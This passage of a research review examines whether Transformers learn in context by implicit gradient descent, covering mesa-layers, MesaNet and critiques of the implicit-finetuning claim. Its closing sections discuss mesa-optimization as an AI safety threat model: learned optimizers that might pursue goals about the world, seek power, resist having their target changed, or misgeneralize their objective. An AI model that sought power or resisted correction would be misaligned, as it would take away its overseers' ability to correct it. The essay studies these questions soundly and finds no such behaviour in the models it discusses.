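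The mechanism should also have a weakness. A network that binds every token to the one before it will learn from the true pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, but also from false pairs $(y_i,x_{i+1})$, whose members are unrelated. Nearly half of its training set is noise. With a few examples, the noise can outweigh the benefit of the true pairs, and in the 2024 version the error does rise before it falls. With many examples, the false pairs average out to no relationship, but they still pull the estimate towards zero. A short calculation shows that ordinary least squares on such data would settle on $W^{*}/2$, so its predictions would point in the right direction but be half as long as they should be.

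Least squares applied to all the pairs, true and false, gave a similar decline in error to the Transformer's. The researchers then trained one token to place after each example, separating $y_i$ from $x_{i+1}$, and the error fell considerably. A trained prefix of 20 tokens reduced it further, mainly early in the sequence.

This is better evidence for token binding than for gradient descent, because any procedure that treats each item as the cause of the next would learn from the same false pairs, whether it then used gradient descent, Newton's method or an exact formula.

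### How the claim narrowed

In the September 2023 abstract, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that Transformers perform so well because of "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". They suggested that the same process might underlie in-context learning in large language models, and cited early language-modelling results as further support. In the abstract for a 2024 ICLR workshop, they kept the hypothesis about Transformers in general but omitted the language-modelling results.

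The October 2024 abstract no longer offers mesa-optimization as the reason for the success of Transformers. It starts from in-context learning and describes only experiments on Transformers trained on synthetic sequences. Its main finding is that training on next-token prediction produces a second learning algorithm inside the network. The language-modelling experiments are now in an appendix.

The new abstract is closer to what the experiments support. Von Oswald and colleagues had already written in the discussion section of the 2023 version that solving least-squares problems by gradient descent was unlikely to be a universal explanation of trained Transformers, but they did not include this caveat in the 2023 abstract.

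### When training finds a gradient step

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked under what conditions training provably leads to the one-step construction. They studied a single linear attention layer whose input tokens were already bound. The sequences were noiseless, and their transition matrices changed each coordinate separately without changing its size. They also assumed that the layer's weights start with a simple diagonal structure.

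If the coordinates of the first state are independent random numbers with mean zero and the relevant averages are finite, training converges to exactly one step of gradient descent from $W=0$. Normally distributed starting states meet these conditions, but Zheng and colleagues also proved that the resulting predictor fails on them, with predictions that average only a fifth of the correct value even when the training sequences are very long.

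The single-layer predictor fails because it uses one fixed learning rate for all coordinates and sequences. Each coordinate keeps its initial size $|x|$ throughout the sequence, so the right learning rate for it is proportional to $1/x^2$, which differs between coordinates and between sequences. Squared error weights mistakes on large values most heavily, so training produces a learning rate that is too small for typical values. The predictor succeeds if every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, because one learning rate is then right for all sequences. Preconditioning would solve the general problem, but a single layer cannot also perform it.

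Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, training does not arrive at plain gradient descent. In their simulations, it arrived at something closer to preconditioned gradient descent. The data therefore determine both whether the model learns a gradient step and whether that step works well. The theorems do not cover softmax, deeper networks or how token binding is learned, all of which matter for the seven-layer model.

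### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

The 2023 version also contains an engineering proposal. If attention layers are approximating the solution to a least-squares problem, one could build a layer that computes it exactly. In the mesa-layer, von Oswald and colleagues treat the keys $k_i$ as inputs and the values $v_i$ as targets, and at every position $t$ the layer finds

$$\hat{W}_t=\arg\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

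It then applies $\hat{W}_t$ to the query. The solution has the closed form

$$\hat{W}_t=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^{\top}+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\Big)^{-1},$$

and dropping the inverse leaves ordinary linear attention. On the simulated linear systems, one mesa-layer with bound tokens did better than six layers of linear attention. This is not surprising, because ridge regression is close to the ideal method for that task.

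The original layer was slow to train because it updated the inverse one position at a time, so it could not use modern AI chips' ability to process a whole sequence in parallel. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced this update with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations. The most expensive part of each iteration has the same form as linear attention, so existing parallel code can handle it. The new layer also has gates that let it gradually forget old tokens, which the original layer could not do without becoming numerically unstable.

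The researchers trained MesaNet models with 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters on a large text dataset. At each size, MesaNet predicted held-out text better, as measured by perplexity, than Transformers and several recurrent designs with the same overall architecture, including Mamba2, xLSTM and DeltaNet. Recurrent models keep a memory of fixed size, so the computation needed for each new token does not grow with the length of the text. Among recurrent models, MesaNet did best on tasks that require information from the whole context, but Transformers were still better at recalling specific items from it.

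With $k$ iterations, a mesa-layer needs roughly $k$ times as many arithmetic operations as linear attention. The speed tests with one-billion-parameter models used 15 or 30 iterations, and training speed nevertheless remained competitive. When the model generates text, the number of iterations can vary with the input, so harder least-squares problems get more computation.

It is doubtful whether any of this is evidence about ordinary Transformers. In the 2023 language experiments, small models with mesa-layers beat those with linear attention and came close to those with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues took this as a hint that standard Transformers might also contain mesa-optimizers, but conceded that performance comparisons could not establish it. A simpler explanation for the advantage over linear attention is that a least-squares fit can store more associations than plain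 addition before they interfere with one another. The mesa-layer would then be useful even if no Transformer learned anything like it.

In the later results, MesaNet and the other recurrent models predicted early tokens in a text especially well, while Transformers did better on later ones. Softmax attention keeps every past token available, whereas a mesa-layer compresses them into matrices of fixed size, and this alone could explain the difference. A Transformer could still be running an optimizer on the tokens it keeps. Finding out would require looking inside a trained language model, because a better score for MesaNet would not show whether a Transformer does this.

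## Whether these models, and language models, are mesa-optimizers

To get from the Zurich papers to a conclusion about AI safety, one needs four premises:

1. Small trained Transformers take gradient steps on an error that they compute from their input.
2. This makes them optimizers in the sense of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues.
3. Language models do the same.
4. Such optimizers could pursue objectives that matter for safety.

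The earlier experiments support the claim about small Transformers, most strongly for a single linear attention layer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on whether large general models can replace specialized ones, raises a doubt about this claim. It cites a study in which Transformers trained on in-context least squares failed on inputs from a different distribution, and treats the failure as a sign of memorization. The failure is evidence that the Transformers had not learned exact least squares, which would also work on the new inputs. It is much weaker evidence against gradient descent with a learned step size, which failed on larger inputs just as the one-layer Transformers did.

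### An objective built into the circuit

Commenters on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, had already disputed whether gradient steps make a network an optimizer. They were discussing *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary of the first paper. davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". nostalgebraist objected that the network cannot adapt to a change of objective. In nostalgebraist's view, the word "optimizer" is meaningless unless it requires this ability, because for any program one can name a function that is highest when the program does what it already does.

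Nostalgebraist distinguishes a program that accepts any function and works out its gradient from a program with the gradient of one particular function written into it. The Zurich construction is the second kind. If a model's errors on two examples are −2 and −4, gradient descent on the squared error multiplies the first input by −2 and the second by −4. Gradient descent on the absolute error would use only the signs of the errors, so it would multiply both inputs by −1. A linear attention layer cannot take the sign of a number, so no setting of its weights would switch it to the absolute error. One could probably design another layer that does this, but it would have the absolute error built in. Nostalgebraist therefore accepts that the network implements "gradient descent on squared error" as a single, fixed procedure, but not that it applies a general method to an objective.

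The charge of vacuity seems too strong for this case. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down a circuit for reducing squared error and then found it in the trained weights, so they did not choose squared error afterwards to fit whatever the network did. The layer is also flexible in that it will fit whatever input-output pairs the context contains. But the point about retargeting stands, because the layer's measure of success stays fixed when the data change.

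The post's author accepted that it makes sense to define an optimizer as a search process that one can retarget, but asked how much retargeting would be enough. For example, the author asked whether a Transformer would be an optimizer if a prompt, or a single number inside the network, could switch it between three measures of error. The author also asked how much of a circuit one could change before it became a different circuit, and suspected that there is no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and other terms in AI alignment.

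Language models come somewhat closer to the case of the switchable prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave five open-weight models eight of their own earlier outputs for a task, each with a score, and measured how this changed the probability of those outputs. On two tasks that involved improving prompts for reading comprehension and mathematics, the correlation between an output's score and the change in its probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about zero, so the models were responding to the scores, not just to the quality of the outputs.

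Kaneko and Baldwin also proved that an attention layer can sum earlier outputs weighted by their scores, much as the reinforcement learning method REINFORCE does. They call the link to policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, a structural analogy. The correlation covers only outputs already in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the models search for better ones. A model could also have learned from ordinary text that high scores mark things worth imitating.

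A further difficulty is that the same computation has more than one correct description. In the second paper, von Oswald and colleagues also describe their algorithm as Bayesian inference, meaning that it finds the most probable transition matrix given the sequence so far. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and each entry of $W$ has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the most probable $W$ is the one that minimizes

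$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{i+1}-Ws_i\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

This is ridge regression with $1/\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. An optimizer and a Bayesian predictor would give the same outputs here, so the choice between the two descriptions has to depend on how the network computes its outputs.

The 2019 definition fits these models only in part. It counts learning algorithms as optimizers, and ordinary gradient descent also moves from one set of parameters to the next without comparing many candidates. A deep network that improves its fit over several layers can therefore reasonably be described as searching, though the case is weaker for a single layer that takes one step. The requirement of an explicitly represented objective is harder to meet. The circuit computes errors and sums their products with the inputs, but it never computes the squared error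 itself, and no separate part of it represents the objective. Von Oswald and colleagues call their result a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization, which is fair on a loose reading of the definition. On a strict reading, the model lacks an explicit objective, one of the definition's two main features.

### The claim about GPT

The boldest claim about language models came from outside the Zurich group. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that in-context learning is implicit finetuning, where finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. They began by dropping the softmax from the attention layer. Its response to a query $q$ then splits into two parts,

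$$\big(W_{0}+\Delta W\big)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (W_V x_i')(W_K x_i')^{\top},$$

where $W_0$ comes from the text of the question and $\Delta W$ from the tokens $x_i'$ of the examples. Since a gradient step also adds a sum of products to a weight matrix, Dai and colleagues called the values $W_V x_i'$ "meta-gradients".

One can rewrite any linear attention layer in this way, whatever it has learned. In the Zurich construction, the sum is a gradient because the value matrix computes an error. The algebra of Dai and colleagues does not require the values in GPT to be errors, so their case depends on their experiments.

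The researchers tested two GPT-type models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in the model's prompt or finetuned the model on the same examples, in one pass and changing only the key and value matrices. Of the questions that each model got wrong before finetuning but right afterwards, the smaller model also got 86% right with the examples in its prompt, and the larger model got 89% right.

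This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, it was 92% for the smaller model, but that model answered 93% of all questions correctly when given examples in the prompt, so a large overlap was likely whatever the mechanism. Finetuning raised the model's accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%, which would be strange if the two procedures were much the same. Dai and colleagues also compared how the two procedures changed the outputs of the attention layers. The average similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger. A score of 1 would mean the changes had the same direction, and random changes scored about zero.

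*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identified a fault in this last measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs to length one before subtracting the original output, so part of the original remained in both differences and made them look alike. If they are large enough, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25, which is more than either model's average. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

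Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On four of five datasets, its attention outputs scored at least as high as the trained model's. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained model did better on three of the five datasets and much better on one (0.31 against 0.05). But a similarity that also appears in an untrained network can't be evidence that training produced an optimizer.

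There is also a structural reason to doubt that a forward pass imitates finetuning. In finetuning, the change to a layer's weights depends on gradients from later layers, but in a forward pass a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent with the same limit, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that prediction's error. It resembled in-context learning more closely than standard gradient descent did, with average similarity scores rising from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. The scores are still low, but Deutch and colleagues do not rule out a looser correspondence.

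None of this directly refutes the Zurich hypothesis, because "gradient descent" refers to different processes. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model's own weights, while von Oswald and colleagues propose that the network uses gradient descent to fit a much smaller model that exists only in its activations.

### Tests on LLaMA and later models

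Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) challenged both versions in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They pointed out that the regression experiments train a network on exactly the kind of problem it will later face, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. Showing that some Transformer can run gradient descent therefore does not show that language models do.

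They also compared the Zurich construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. The construction would leave more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices at zero, and LLaMA's matrices had far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence that LLaMA works differently, because a network could store the same quantities in rotated coordinates, which would fill the matrices without changing the algorithm. A better objection is that the construction divides the learning rate by the number of examples and cannot adjust when that number changes. The number was fixed in the basic regression experiments, but it varies between a language model's prompts.

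Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues tested whether the same is true of LLaMA-7B's predictions by giving it eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. The predictions varied considerably, more than they did after finetuning with training methods that can themselves depend on order. This is evidence against the model doing exact gradient descent on the whole set. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism in the second Zurich paper, where the network learns from neighbouring items. Reordering the examples changes the false pairs, which join one example's output to the next example's input, and so changes the prediction even if the network solves its least-squares problem perfectly.

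Shen and colleagues also finetuned LLaMA-7B on the examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those it produced when the examples were in the prompt. The two lists overlapped less than lists from prompts with the examples in different orders. This held whether they finetuned the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, which they chose because the Zurich construction stores its starting weights there. They could not search all the possible smaller models inside LLaMA, and changing a value matrix to predict text better differs from fitting a temporary linear model in the activations. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

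The studies from 2026 give no more support to the idea of implicit finetuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages defined by grammar rules, either by finetuning or by putting strings from the language in the prompt. These languages could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. When the models had only partly learned a language, the two methods produced similar probabilities for the same strings, but the probabilities diverged as the models became more proficient. If in-context learning were a form of finetuning, the probabilities should have stayed similar. In-context learning also depended on which tokens the language used, while finetuning was largely unaffected, so associations from earlier training probably still influence what a model learns from its prompt.

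In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with two simple classifiers that used the same examples. One was logistic regression, a linear method that they took to represent gradient descent. The other labelled each case by a vote among the most similar examples. When the examples were relevant to the question, both classifiers often gave the same labels as the language models, though the vote matched them slightly more often. When the examples were less relevant, the agreement weakened and the language models often did better than either classifier, probably by relying on what they had already learned.

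The slight preference for voting does little to distinguish the hypotheses, because a single gradient step from zero weights also amounts to a similarity-weighted vote. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might have matched the language models more closely.

A language model may also use different mechanisms for different tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each state's probability depends only on the previous state. With few chains in the training data, the network memorized them and used the context to recognize which one it was seeing. With many chains, it learned to count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that also worked on new chains. With an intermediate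 number, it first learned this general method and later replaced it with memorization. The results show how one architecture can either recognize a task or learn it from the context, depending on how varied its training data is and how long it trains, though these networks were not language models.

The counting method uses an induction head, a two-layer circuit that other researchers had already linked to in-context learning in language models. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, and the second finds earlier matches for the current token and predicts what followed them. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the first layer is the same as their token binding. This is the closest connection between their experiments and language models, but it covers only the preparation of the data. The second layer retrieves close matches rather than fitting a linear model.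 Retrieval also suits text, where words and phrases recur, much better than it suits their random states.

Von Oswald has been more cautious about language models than some readers of the work. In a reply under the Alignment Forum post, von Oswald claimed to understand the mechanism only for the simple problems in the first paper, and mentioned looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models. The October 2024 version of the second paper still calls for more work outside its controlled setting. Von Oswald's website, which has news up to May 2026, lists no test in pretrained models among its research highlights. MesaNet does not provide one, because the group trained those models from scratch, on 15 or 50 billion tokens, with an optimizer built into the architecture.

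The evidence therefore goes against the claim that in-context learning in language models amounts to finetuning. The narrower idea that some layers fit small temporary models to the context by something like gradient descent could still be true. But none of these studies found such a process in a language model's weights, and the strongest evidence for it in the small Transformers came from their weights.

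### Predicting a sequence and acting on the world

If language models do contain such a mechanism, its objective would be to fit a temporary model to the text so far, which is very different from an objective about the world. A program that fits a curve to last week's sales minimizes an error without assessing what happens once someone reads the forecast. A program that chooses prices to raise next week's sales has to compare its actions by their effects. Gaining more control over the shop, or preventing anyone from changing its target, might then help it raise sales. The optimizer in the Zurich experiments is like the curve-fitting program, since it scores candidate values of $W$ by how well they match states that the network has already processed.

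One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion objected to davidad's reading, arguing that the worrying consequences of optimization, such as seeking power, depend on what a system optimizes, and that much of the discussion does not apply to a function that ignores real-world consequences. Another replied that the 2019 definition doesn't mention such consequences, and that if it did, the ordinary training of neural networks would not count as optimization either. The second participant agreed that the small Transformers are not power-seeking agents, but argued that the result should still shift the views of anyone who had dismissed the possibility of such agents because they thought neural networks could not implement any optimizer.

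That reply is right, but it means the papers only remove one reason for thinking mesa-optimizers are impossible. They don't make it much more likely that a network would develop goals about the world. Evidence on that would have to come from how models reason and act.

The few-shot test in the second paper somewhat resembles the failure that Hubinger and colleagues feared, although von Oswald and colleagues do not present it that way. During training, each state determined the next one apart from noise, so fitting every neighbouring pair was a good way to predict. In the few-shot test, nearly half of the pairs lacked this relation, but the network kept fitting them, much as the agent trained in mazes with red doors might keep seeking red things.

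The comparison has limits. One could equally describe the network's mistake as a false assumption that one rule governs every step of the sequence. For a system that only fits data, a false assumption may be no different from a wrong objective. The mistake was harmless because its only effect was a worse prediction. A trained separator token easily reduced it, and nothing in the network's objective favored resisting the correction.
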